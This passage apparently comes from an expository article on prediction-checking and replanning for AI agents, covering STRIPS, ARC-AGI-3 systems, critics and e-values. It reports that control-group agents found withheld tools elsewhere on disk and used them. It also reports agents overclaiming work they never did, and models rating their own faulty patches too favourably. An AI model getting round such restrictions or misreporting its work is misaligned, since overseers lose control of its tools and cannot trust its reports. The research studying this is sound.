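| 2. Ask Priya for $20 | She pays, or the request stays pending | She declines and writes, "I never made it" | Discarded |
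| 3. Ask the other four for $20 each | They pay, or the requests stay pending | Never runs | |

Step 3 would have run without an error, but the $20 figure is based on six people having eaten. Priya's reply refutes that, so the agent makes a new plan to ask the other four for $24 each.

The choice of prediction matters as much here as the choice of falsifier does before a write. If the agent had predicted only that the payment app would accept the request, the result would have matched and step 3 would have run. The agent also had to wait for Priya's answer, because if it had sent all five requests within a second, the result of the first would have come too late to stop the others.

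### Triangle tables

Robot planners used a version of this loop more than fifty years ago. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two programs for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS made the plans and PLANEX supervised their execution. For each action, STRIPS stored a precondition, a list of facts the action makes true and a list of facts it makes false.

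In one of their examples, a robot fetches a box from the next room in two steps. It goes through a door from room 1 to room 2, then pushes the box back through the door. STRIPS stored such a plan in a triangle table, with a column for each action. The top cell of a column lists the facts the action makes true, and each cell below keeps only those that later actions have not undone. An extra column on the left holds the facts from the starting state that the plan relies on.

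PLANEX could use this table to find what Fikes and colleagues call a kernel for each step. A kernel contains the facts that must hold now for the plan to work from that step onwards, except those the remaining steps will bring about.

| Where the robot can pick up the plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| Step 1, go through the door | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door connects them |
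| Step 2, push the box | The robot and the box are both in room 2, and the door connects the rooms |
| Nothing left to do | The box is in room 1 |

Suppose the robot tries step 1 and then looks around. If it is still in room 1 because it missed the doorway, the first row holds and it can try again. If somebody has already moved the box to room 1, the last row holds and it can stop. If the box is now in room 3, no row holds and the robot needs a new plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version of PLANEX, which was already designed to execute only the part of a plan still needed to complete the task.

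This is more forgiving than a plain comparison of prediction and result. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that means to push a box to a window and climb on it to close the window. It can't get the box there because another box is already under the window. The robot's prediction has failed, but the second box serves just as well, so the plan continues. (They admit that their real robot could not close windows.)

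### Expectations

Later planning researchers call the predicted facts "expectations". *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) traces the central role of expectations partly to *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (Cox, 2007), which describes an agent that generates its own goals. In the cycle Dannenhauer and colleagues set out, an agent detects a discrepancy, explains it, formulates new goals if necessary, and selects one to pursue. For example, a naval convoy that meets an unknown vessel may hold its position and send an escort to investigate instead of looking for another route.

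They also distinguish several kinds of expectation. The dinner-bill examples below are invented and suppose that the agent has sent two of its requests.

| Kind | What the agent compares with the environment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual action | The preconditions and effects of one action | The second request is pending |
| Informed | The accumulated effects of every action so far | Both requests are still in place |
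| Goal-regressed | Whatever the remaining steps and the goal require | The other guests still owe their shares |
| State-based | The whole state the planner predicted | Every balance and notification is as predicted |

A state-based check would stop the plan over an unrelated notification. Goal-regressed expectations avoid this because, like a kernel, they include only the conditions that the rest of the plan needs to reach the goal.

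Checking more often takes more effort when the agent has to look for the facts. Dannenhauer and colleagues prove that minimising this effort is PSPACE-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes a simulated rescue boat whose action definitions include the values each action should produce. A monitor compares these expectations with the state after the action. Waves can knock rescued people overboard, but the boat detects the loss only when it delivers fewer people than expected. It then returns to the area it surveyed last. An informed expectation about the number of people aboard, checked after every move, would presumably reveal the loss sooner.

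### Predicting the next frame of a game

In these older systems, a person had to specify what every action does, but in some recent ones, a language model works this out and writes it as a program.

Several of them play ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple visual games with no stated rules or objective. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, is higher when an agent completes levels in few actions compared with people. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, has a coding agent write a Python model of the game and test it against everything the agent has seen. The agent plans inside the model, and an executor plays the plan in the real game. After each action, the executor compares the predicted frame with the observed one and stops at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The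 agent can bypass the executor and play directly, although its prompt instructs it to treat any mismatch as an error that it must fix first.

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) builds the comparison between predictions and results into the only authorised tool for playing. When a prediction fails, the tool cancels the remaining actions and returns the frame that refuted the model. Kepler scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and 95.97% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from replays of final solutions, and Wu developed the system on the same games, so they don't measure how well Kepler plays unseen games.

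Kepler's model may leave parts of a frame unpredicted, such as a status bar or an animation. If it predicts nothing, the action still runs, and Kepler labels it "UNVERIFIED". If the model's code crashes, the action runs with a warning. A mistaken plan can therefore continue without any failed predictions. An agent that has just started a new game has no basis for predicting anything and must act to learn, so refusing every action without a prediction would prevent it from learning. For an agent with real accounts, it might be more sensible to let reads run without predictions and require one for every write.

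### Do the comparisons help?

Nobody has measured how much the comparisons contribute to these scores. Wu tried to run Kepler's models without its tools, but all six agents in the control group found the tools elsewhere on the disk and used them. Wu withdrew the conclusions from that experiment, including a claim that the tools made almost no difference. Rodionov has no clean ablation either. In preliminary runs, simpler agents seemed to do about as well, but those runs used an older setup that leaked information.

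Results that Wu collects from other systems suggest that strong models may not need the comparisons for these games.

| System | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler | 100.00% | 95.97% |
| VISTA, which looks at images of the game and need not write a model of it | 100.00% | 98.27% |
| arc-code, an ordinary coding agent with an 11-line prompt | 96.2% | 73.7% |

The teams followed different procedures, so small differences in their results mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did worse with the minimal prompt, but VISTA made up the difference without an executable model. According to Wu, four ARC-AGI-3 systems independently adopted the practice of stopping a plan when a prediction fails. This shows that the practice appeals to designers, but it isn't evidence that the practice works.

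A good record of predictions can also be misleading. In one game, Kepler's agent reported that its model reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded transitions, and in its notes it attributed the other 15 to game-over signals. It then searched about 410 million configurations for a way to finish the last level and found none. The model lacked a rule about how moving objects are deflected. The agent had been comparing only settled frames, and the rule later became visible in the animation between them.

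Rodionov suspects a related problem in the games where the agent did worse: it may commit to a wrong model early and keep refining it. A plan contains only steps that the model predicts will work, so following the plan tests the model only along the route the agent already favours. The agent is then like the player in Wason's game who keeps proposing triples that fit the guess. Rodionov suggests prompting the agent to choose some actions because their results could refute the model.

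### Asking for refuting experiments

ULTRADISCOVERY tests that idea. The version of its agent that looked for refuting tests, described earlier, intervened more often but learned little more. This result can be compared with those of two other additions that Li and colleagues made to the same basic agent.

| Addition | What it does | Extra findings per episode, out of 18 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
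| Falsification | Keeps rival explanations with predicted outcomes | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
| Self-critique | Periodically rewrites a summary of the best explanation, open puzzles and contradicted beliefs | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
| Evolution | Varies a set of candidate explanations and keeps those that best fit past events | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

The three gains are nearly the same, and all three intervals include zero. Falsification needed about twenty times as many extra model calls as self-critique. Its only distinctive effect on behaviour was to change the share of episodes without any intervention, which stayed near the basic agent's level under the other two additions.

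The agents were much better at rejecting a theory than at replacing it. The eleven models in the main comparison had been taught a false assumption. When they had to work out the world's hidden structure themselves, they gave up that assumption in an average of 46% of episodes, but none of them proposed the unseen entity that explained the results. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's coding tool, got further and redefined the relevant variables in five of eight episodes, but it didn't identify the entity either.

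An agent that compares predictions with results can discard a failed plan more easily than it can find a better one. If the prediction failed because of a mechanism the agent has never considered, its next plan may be no better than the last.

### Robots and noisy results

A frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game either matches the prediction or doesn't. A robot's sensors are noisy, so a strict comparison would often stop the robot when nothing is wrong. Even if noise causes a false mismatch in just 5% of steps, a 20-step plan has a 64% chance of at least one.

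Predicting a range instead of an exact value can keep small variations from counting as discrepancies. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software does this by setting upper and lower bounds for quantities such as speed.

In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) check a robot's results against predictions written as true-or-false conditions. The robot starts with a physics simulator that lacks some mechanism, such as glue or wind. A coding agent experiments, writes the missing mechanism as a program, and estimates its parameters. It also attaches expected outcomes to each skill in a plan. For example, lifting one of two glued blocks might carry the condition `Attached(a, b)`. After the skill runs, the agent evaluates the condition on many possible states of the world that fit its noisy readings. If the condition holds in fewer than half of them, the plan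 stops by default.

EMPIRIC solved every task in all 25 simulated runs, while three baselines with the same model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 14 to 16. Its median run took 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the simplest baseline. Much of the advantage probably comes from the simulator and the parameter estimates. Liang and colleagues removed parts of the system in two ablations, but neither removed the comparison of expected and actual outcomes.

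Mistakes in recognising objects are harder to tolerate than small errors of position. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives two examples from a household robot that uses a vision-language model to interpret images. In one, a radio behind the robot's gripper leads the model to report wrongly that the robot is holding a book. The robot goes to the shelf, finds that it has no book, and has to replan. In the other, a bowl is out of sight in a cabinet, and the robot keeps planning to go to it and never finishes.

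Their own system keeps a probability for each fact and replans when the remaining plan has become improbable. To update a fact, it multiplies the odds from earlier images by the odds from the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is 90% sure it is holding the book, and a blurred image suggests only a 30% chance. The new odds are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9,

or a probability of 0.79. A second image like it would bring the probability down to 0.62. A robot that replans below 0.7 would thus carry on after one bad image but stop after two. If the model answers that it can't tell, the system sets the new probability to 0.5, which leaves the belief unchanged.

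This helps only if the errors are fairly independent. A model that mistakes the radio for a book in one image may well make the same mistake in the next, and the robot would then become more confident in the wrong answer.

### When the first mistake is the one that matters

Even a perfect comparison of prediction and result happens only after the agent has acted. Priya has already received a request for a dinner she missed, and the loop can only prevent similar mistakes with the other guests.

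The damage can be greater if the agent replans only when the environment rejects an action. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) calls such agents "aggressive". They fill every gap with an assumption and plan all the way to the goal, whereas "conservative" agents plan only on facts they have been given or observed. A payment app would normally accept a well-formed request for the wrong amount, so an aggressive agent could send all five requests without revising its plan.

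*Devil's Advocate* (2024) describes an earlier agent that prepared alternatives before acting, in case its chosen action turned out badly. It stored them in a stack, each with the state to which it applied. The agent didn't test whether the chosen action was wrong before taking it. After it reached a new state, a language model judged whether the current subtask and the whole task were complete. To try an alternative, the agent took it off the stack and went back to the state stored with it.

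Returning to the previous page and trying an alternative works well when the agent has only followed the wrong link on a website. If it has placed an order, going back restores what the agent sees but does not cancel the order, so the alternative may produce a second one.

One set of tasks in EMPIRIC poses a physical version of the same problem. The robot releases balloons tied to a box so that the box settles at a given height. It cannot undo a release, and a balloon that reaches the ceiling bursts. The full system solved all five runs. It solved two without its fitted parameter estimates and three without explicit treatment of uncertainty, and all five failures happened because a balloon burst.

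In one failed run, the simulation predicted that the box would clear the ceiling by 15 millimetres. Earlier predictions had been wrong by more than that, but the agent trusted this one and released the balloons. The full system used its past errors to reject releases with such a small margin. Comparing predictions with results can show an agent how far to trust its next prediction before it risks a burst it can't undo.

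## When stopping an action helps and when it hurts

A checker can be right about most steps and still interrupt most tasks. Suppose an agent makes 20 writes in a task, all correct, and its checker wrongly blocks 7% of correct writes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the checker blocks none of the 20 writes is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%, so it interrupts about 77% of faultless runs at least once. To reduce that to 10%, the checker could wrongly block only about one in 190 correct writes.

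Real errors probably aren't independent. If a word in the task is ambiguous, the same objection may come up at every write, and the false blocks will be concentrated in fewer tasks. The average is still 1.4 false blocks per faultless task.

An interrupted run can still succeed. The agent may propose the same write again and lose only time, or it may abandon a plan that was working.

### Recoveries and disruptions

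Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicts during a run whether the run will fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or let the action stand and added a warning. Three rates describe the outcome:

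- The failure rate *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails when it works alone.
- The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that turn into successes with the critic.
- The disruption rate *d* is the share of the agent's successes that turn into failures with the critic.

Out of *N* tasks, the agent alone fails *pN*, and the critic rescues *prN* of them. The agent alone succeeds in (1 − *p*)*N*, and the critic spoils (1 − *p*)*dN* of those. The success rate therefore changes by

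*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

This is positive when *p*·*r* + *p*·*d* > *d*, which gives the condition

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

If the critic fixes failing runs and breaks successful ones at the same rate, it helps only an agent that fails more than half of its tasks. It makes a reliable agent worse, because most of that agent's runs would have succeeded without it.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating the three rates in a small pilot before switching a critic on. In 50 games of ALFWorld, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B had *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56 / 0.68, or 0.82, and the agent's failure rate is above it. The predicted gain is

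0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points. The critic spoiled more than half of the agent's successes and still helped, because there were so few of them.

In the full run of 202 games, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, a gain of 2.8 points. The agent alone failed 94% of these games, so the pilot's recovery and disruption rates would have predicted a gain of about 8 points. The formula is just arithmetic, so the uncertainty is in whether a pilot's rates carry over to the full run. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time wins only five or six of 50 games, too few to estimate *d* well.

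### A good predictor that made agents worse

The critic scored well in tests on tasks it had not seen, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen case that ends in failure than to a randomly chosen case that ends in success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the critic with rollbacks produced these success rates:

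| Agent's model | Alone | With the critic | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | −3.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | −26.0 |

Much of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. With Qwen-3-8B, interrupting random steps as often as the critic did gave 49% success, against 51% with the critic. Whenever the critic turned a success into a failure, the agent alone would have answered correctly within its first two steps. For example, when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the search set off more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

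Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail adds 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result adds 7 to 11 points, but an agent that sends payment requests can't send two sets and keep the better one.

Their success rates are more reliable evidence than their separate estimates of *r* and *d*. For GLM-4.7, they count 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Those counts imply a clear gain, but their results show none on either benchmark.

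### What a high AUROC can hide

A predictor can earn a high AUROC without using any information about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard one 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives successful and failed runs the same score.

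On a large collection of coding runs, scores based only on each task's failure rate predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.945. Monitors that read the early steps of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 among runs of the same task. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when a monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found the same pattern on a benchmark of software bugs. The share of other models that failed to fix a bug predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's steps reached about 0.62.

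Vasudev and colleagues also computed their critic's AUROC across different tasks, so part of the 0.94 may reflect the critic's ability to recognize hard tasks. That ability isn't enough to identify which payment to stop.

A falsifier applies to a single step, but Oh and colleagues compare BlackSwan's rejection rates between failed and completed tasks, which are mostly different tasks. The rates may differ only because harder tasks attract more objections. Repeated runs of the same task would show whether the verdicts distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

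### Why BlackSwan may avoid the paradox

BlackSwan improved agents that were already doing well, where the formula leaves the least room for a gain. On AppWorld's normal tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 83.9% alone and 91.1% with BlackSwan. Here *p* is 0.161, so to gain 7.2 points BlackSwan must have rescued at least 45% of the failures, even if it spoiled no successes. It spoiled at most 11% of the successes, even if it rescued every failure. These limits are rough because they come from one run of each system, but they are far from the critic's 12% and 56% in the ALFWorld pilot.

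BlackSwan rejects more than half of the actions it checks, so fewer interruptions can't explain its result. A likelier reason is the information the agent receives when it is stopped. The critic's warning, "this action may lead to task failure," gives no reason, so an agent whose action was correct has nothing to check and may start to change things at random. When BlackSwan stops an agent, the agent receives Priya's message, which shows that the objection concerns the list of recipients. The agent can then correct the list, or see that the message is about a different dinner.

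This explanation is a hypothesis, but it has some indirect support, since longer criticism evidently isn't enough. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a fuller explanation written by the agent's own model, but added no new evidence. This raised success with Qwen-3-8B from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone, and lowered success with MiniMax-M2.1 from 36.7% to 24.7%. Jiang and colleagues' Self-Refine check, which also gathered no evidence, lowered completion too.

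Other differences between the systems could explain the result just as well. The critic could interrupt any step, including the first, while BlackSwan lets the agent read freely. The critic's agents had only 15 actions per task, so a single detour could use up most of them. BlackSwan also runs the fourth draft whatever the verdict, so a repeated false objection can't block a task indefinitely. The models and benchmarks also differ. A direct test, which neither team ran, would block the same writes in two sets of runs and show the agent the refuting observation in one set and only a warning in the other.

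### One decisive contradiction or several weak clues

BlackSwan blocks a write on a single confirmed falsifier, which works well if the finding is as strong as a cancellation message. Often the evidence is weaker, such as a photo of the dinner that shows too few faces or a guest who went quiet in the group chat that evening. Each clue could easily have an innocent explanation, but several together might justify stopping the payment.

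POPPER, the system for testing scientific hypotheses, uses e-values to combine evidence. An e-value is a nonnegative number that a test computes from data, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It resembles the payout of a $1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet is not expected to make money, so a payout of $10 is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. The chance that the e-value reaches 1/*α* when the hypothesis is true is at most *α*, so a test with *α* = 0.10 uses a threshold of 10.

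In the dinner bill example, the hypothesis is that the payment requests are right. With the invented figures from earlier, a cancellation message appears in 80% of wrong cases and 5% of right ones. The e-value is therefore 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, if the checker finds the message, and 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, if it doesn't. When the requests are right, the average e-value is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21, which equals 1 as required. A weak clue that appears in 60% of wrong cases and 30% of right ones would have an e-value of 2 if present and 0.57 if absent.

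The checker multiplies the e-values together and blocks the requests if the product reaches 10:

| Findings | Product | Block? |
|---|---|---|
| One cancellation message | 16 | Yes |
| Three weak clues present | 8 | No |
| Four weak clues present | 16 | Yes |
| Four weak clues present, a fifth absent | 9.1 | No |

Four weak clues count as much as one strong contradiction. The checker can look for any number of clues and stop at any point, and the chance of blocking a correct step stays at or below 10%. BlackSwan blocks a step on any one confirmed falsifier, a rule that sets no limit on that chance.

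Long tasks need a higher bar. To keep the chance of any false block across 20 writes below 10%, the checker could limit the chance for each write to 0.5%, which raises the bar to 200. A single cancellation message would then no longer be enough to stop a payment.

### How well POPPER controls errors

POPPER's tests produce p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. It converts each p-value into an e-value with

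*e* = *κ* · *p*^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is between 0 and 1 and *p* is the p-value.

In one example, Huang and colleagues ask whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein. POPPER tries to refute the opposite hypothesis, that it does not. Setting *κ* to ½ reproduces their published totals:

| Evidence tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
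|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change the gene's activity | None reported | 0.5 (implied) | 1.3 (implied) |
| Rare variants in the gene | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The uninformative tests halve the total, but the last test raises it well above 10, so POPPER concludes that the gene regulates the protein.

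To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. They aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and POPPER's rates on three benchmarks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. It validated between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values that assumes the tests are independent, had false-positive rates of 17% to 31%.

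Those results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate was 23% on one benchmark and 78% on another. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model designs and runs tests that meet the guarantee's assumptions.

### Which assumptions an agent's checks may break

The guarantee requires every test to follow from the hypothesis. If the payment requests are right, evidence against them must be as rare as its e-value implies. Counting a cancellation of next week's dinner as evidence against them breaks this rule. Huang and colleagues attribute 17% of POPPER's failures to tests that did not follow from the hypothesis.

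The model must also choose each test before it sees the data, which BlackSwan does not ensure because the agent's history stays visible. Multiplying e-values also counts overlapping evidence twice. For example, a photo without Priya and a commenter's question about where she is are nearly one clue, but multiplying their e-values treats them as separate.

The decision to stop testing must depend only on the evidence so far, which is easy for an agent to satisfy. A fixed limit of 50 probes does no harm. A redraft, however, is a new hypothesis that the model has shaped to fit the old evidence, so the checker should reset the product to 1 and look for new evidence.

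The 80% and 5% are invented and would also have to be replaced with measured values. A developer could estimate the 5% by running the checker on past steps known to be correct and counting how often it confirms each kind of falsifier. Until then, it seems sensible to let only a decisive finding block a write. The agent could still respond to weak clues by running another probe or asking the user a question.

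### Redraft, replan, ask or abandon

Once the checker has stopped a write, the right response depends on what the evidence shows to be wrong.

| Response | When it fits | Example for the dinner bill |
|---|---|---|
| Redraft the write | The error affects only this write | Priya did not come, so the agent drops her name and recalculates the share |
| Replan | The error undermines the approach | A friend paid the restaurant, so the user owes money instead of being owed it |
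| Ask the user | The evidence fits more than one reading of the task | The restaurant charged for Priya's empty seat |
| Abandon the task | Nothing useful remains to be done | The guests all paid the user in cash |

Shi and Assunção make a similar argument about coding agents. If a bug is too hard for most models, the agent should stop or ask a human. If the model is weak, a stronger one should take over, and if a capable model has had a bad run, it should try again. They analysed repeated runs by two older models on 522 bugs. Differences in bug difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same bug accounted for 42%. Retrying could therefore fix many failures, but a failure score doesn't show which ones, whereas a confirmed falsifier at least points to a part of the step.

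### When a plan is worth repairing

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for an agent partway through a plan. The main quantity is the depth of the damage, *z*, the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. Suppose the dinner-bill plan has seven steps left: drawing up the guest list, calculating the share and sending five requests. If one guest's payment address is wrong, only one request is affected and the depth is 1/7. If the guest list is wrong, everything after it is in doubt and the depth is 1.

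The model gives each option a value:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*z*) − *c*ᵣ(*z*) − *σ*·*D*ᵣ(*z*)
- New plan: *V* − *c*ₚ − *σ*·*D*ₚ
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of finishing with the best plan now available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The two *c* terms measure the computation each revision requires. The *D* terms measure how far each revision departs from the old plan, and *σ* measures how much that departure hurts people who were relying on the old plan. *W* is the value of giving up or handing the task to a person.

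Repair is worth less as the damage gets deeper, while the value of a new plan stays the same, so the best policy is a threshold on depth. With Tewari's illustrative values and *σ* = 0.25, a new plan is worth 31.0, and repair is worth 38.0 at a depth of 0.2, 33.6 at 0.5 and 28.2 at 0.8. The agent should therefore repair the plan up to a depth of about 0.65 and replace it beyond that. If abandoning the task is worth more than 31.0, a new plan is never the best choice, and the agent should repair shallow damage and abandon the task when the damage is deep.

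The threshold falls to about 0.32 if nobody minds changes to the plan (*σ* = 0). If computing a new plan also takes no effort, the agent should replan after every disturbance. Language models have made planning easy, so in this model the main reason to keep an imperfect plan is that other people depend on it. If the user has told everyone to expect a request for $20, changing the amount means explaining why.

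The structure of a plan also matters because it determines how many steps an error puts in doubt. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, a single random error puts an average of 5.5 steps in doubt. The average falls to 3 for two separate chains of five steps, and to 1 if all ten steps are independent. Repairs also make later changes harder, so after enough of them the agent is better off starting over.

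Investigating the depth of the damage is worthwhile only if the answer could change the agent's decision. Suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Without investigating, the agent should choose a new plan, worth 31.0. If it investigates, it can repair at 0.5 and replan at 0.8, for an average of 32.3. Investigating is therefore worthwhile if it lowers that average by less than 1.3.

Tewari checked the theorems numerically, evaluating the basic model 1.6 million times without finding a violation. This supports the algebra, but Tewari ran no experiments on real agents. The mathematical model does fit some published results. On one travel-planning benchmark, for example, replanning beat repair only when several disruptions coincided and the agent used the strongest language model.

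The model also assumes that something is broken. After a false block, nothing is broken, and a repair or a new plan may replace a good step with a worse one. Asking the user is the only response that can reveal the checker's mistake, but in the model, handing the task to a person counts as abandoning it. For the dinner bill, a question such as "Was Priya there last night?" takes seconds to answer, and then the agent can continue. At the 7% error rate from the start of this section, a user would get an average of 1.4 needless questions in a task of 20 correct writes. Most people would probably accept that for payments, but not for minor choices such as a shirt size.

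## Wrong actions that these checks miss

A user can overrule a checker that stops a good step, but may not find out for days that it let a bad one through.

These checks miss bad outcomes for several reasons. The agent may never propose a step that the task needs, or the model may write no falsifier that describes the error. The deciding evidence may be unavailable, false or outdated. The user's words may also be ambiguous in a way that no evidence can resolve.

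### Steps the agent never proposes

BlackSwan and ACCORD check a write when the agent proposes it, so they miss writes the agent should have proposed but didn't. If a sixth guest turns up uninvited and the agent never drafts a request to them, there is no request to check. Similarly, the agent that deleted a payment card from one app proposed a correct write, but it never looked for the card in the other apps.

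Oh and colleagues counted the errors that each agent made on AppWorld's challenge tasks with thinking on. Every agent's most common error was omission, which means never making a required change. BlackSwan omitted 16.1 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for the rebuilt ACCORD. It also made 39% fewer changes with wrong values and 26% fewer collateral changes, which alter something the agent should have left alone.

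Missing changes fell by 35%, while failed tasks in the main comparison fell by more than half, from about 37 per 100 to 15. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, the tasks that BlackSwan still fails probably contain more errors each.

### Asking what is not done yet

BlackSwan's remedy for omission is its check on the action that ends the task, which the agent has to propose by itself, with no other code. The model looks for three problems:

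- an action that the agent never carried out
- an action that it carried out for only some of the objects, or without a detail the task asked for
- an action that it carried out on the wrong objects

The harness also gives the model a list of likely omissions, drawn from the table that matches the user's words to functions in each app. These are functions that would change something and that the agent never called. The list covers only apps the agent has explored. If a second app stores the payment card and the agent never opened that app, the list will not include its delete function.

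BlackSwan rejected the final action in only 2.9% of successful tasks, against 20.7% of failed ones. A rescued task counts as a success, so the check can have rescued at most about 2.5 of every 100 tasks. Most of BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD must therefore come from something other than this check.

The model catches some omissions earlier, while testing a related write. In the alarm task, it found the third cancelled meeting when it checked the code that disabled the first two alarms. Without a related write, only the end check can catch an omission, and in most failed tasks that check did not stop the agent from finishing.

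### Reports that conceal a gap

An agent's account of its work is unreliable evidence of what it left out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed payment-handling code and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and it missed two of the four planted defects. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned a software team's next round of work after opening 24 of 519 files. It reported evaluating 210 issues but flagged none of the three planted problems.

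A checker that reads only these summaries will find nothing false in the first and may have no reason to doubt the second. A program could easily detect both gaps by comparing the list of files with the log of files opened.

Omissions are also hard to spot in an argument. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered chains of reasoning and tested whether people and language models noticed. Both found a missing premise harder to detect than a contradiction or an invented fact. The models also gave varying answers when asked the same question about missing premises repeatedly, so one check of a finished task may miss an omission that another would catch.

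### When the checker shares the mistake

A check can search the right app for the right kind of error and still miss it. In the alarm task, ACCORD's checker tried to verify that the agent had missed no cancellations, but it searched for "cancel", much as the agent had. The search returned the two emails the agent had already handled and a cancelled reunion, which the checker rightly ignored. It then approved the result without finding the third email.

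BlackSwan's model did find that email, but it can fail in the same way whenever a misreading of the task also shapes the falsifiers.

A model may miss an error in its own work that it could recognise elsewhere, or it may not recognise the error at all.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the first weakness by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the text might state that 1 + 1 is 3. The measure is

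blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the fraction by which its accuracy falls when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's. For example, if a model reached the right answer 60% of the time when the error came from the user and 21% of the time when the error seemed to be its own, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct themselves.

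Those errors were planted, but Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as somebody else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as another author's may help with slips but do little for real misunderstandings. However, these models had no outside evidence. A checker that can open the user's messages should do better once it has a reason to.

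### Judging a draft in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ten newer models, including some that reason at length. The models wrote code patches and then rated them. In a fresh conversation, their ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose most for faulty patches. Allowing the models to reason longer did not consistently help.

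The bias came from where the patch appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch was not enough to cause the bias.

BlackSwan keeps the draft in the conversation as the model's own turn, which is the arrangement that produced the bias. Its instructions to "argue against yourself" may offset some of the bias, because the model has to name possible faults instead of giving a rating. Oh and colleagues did not test a version in which the model writes the falsifiers in a fresh conversation.

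### Does a different model help?

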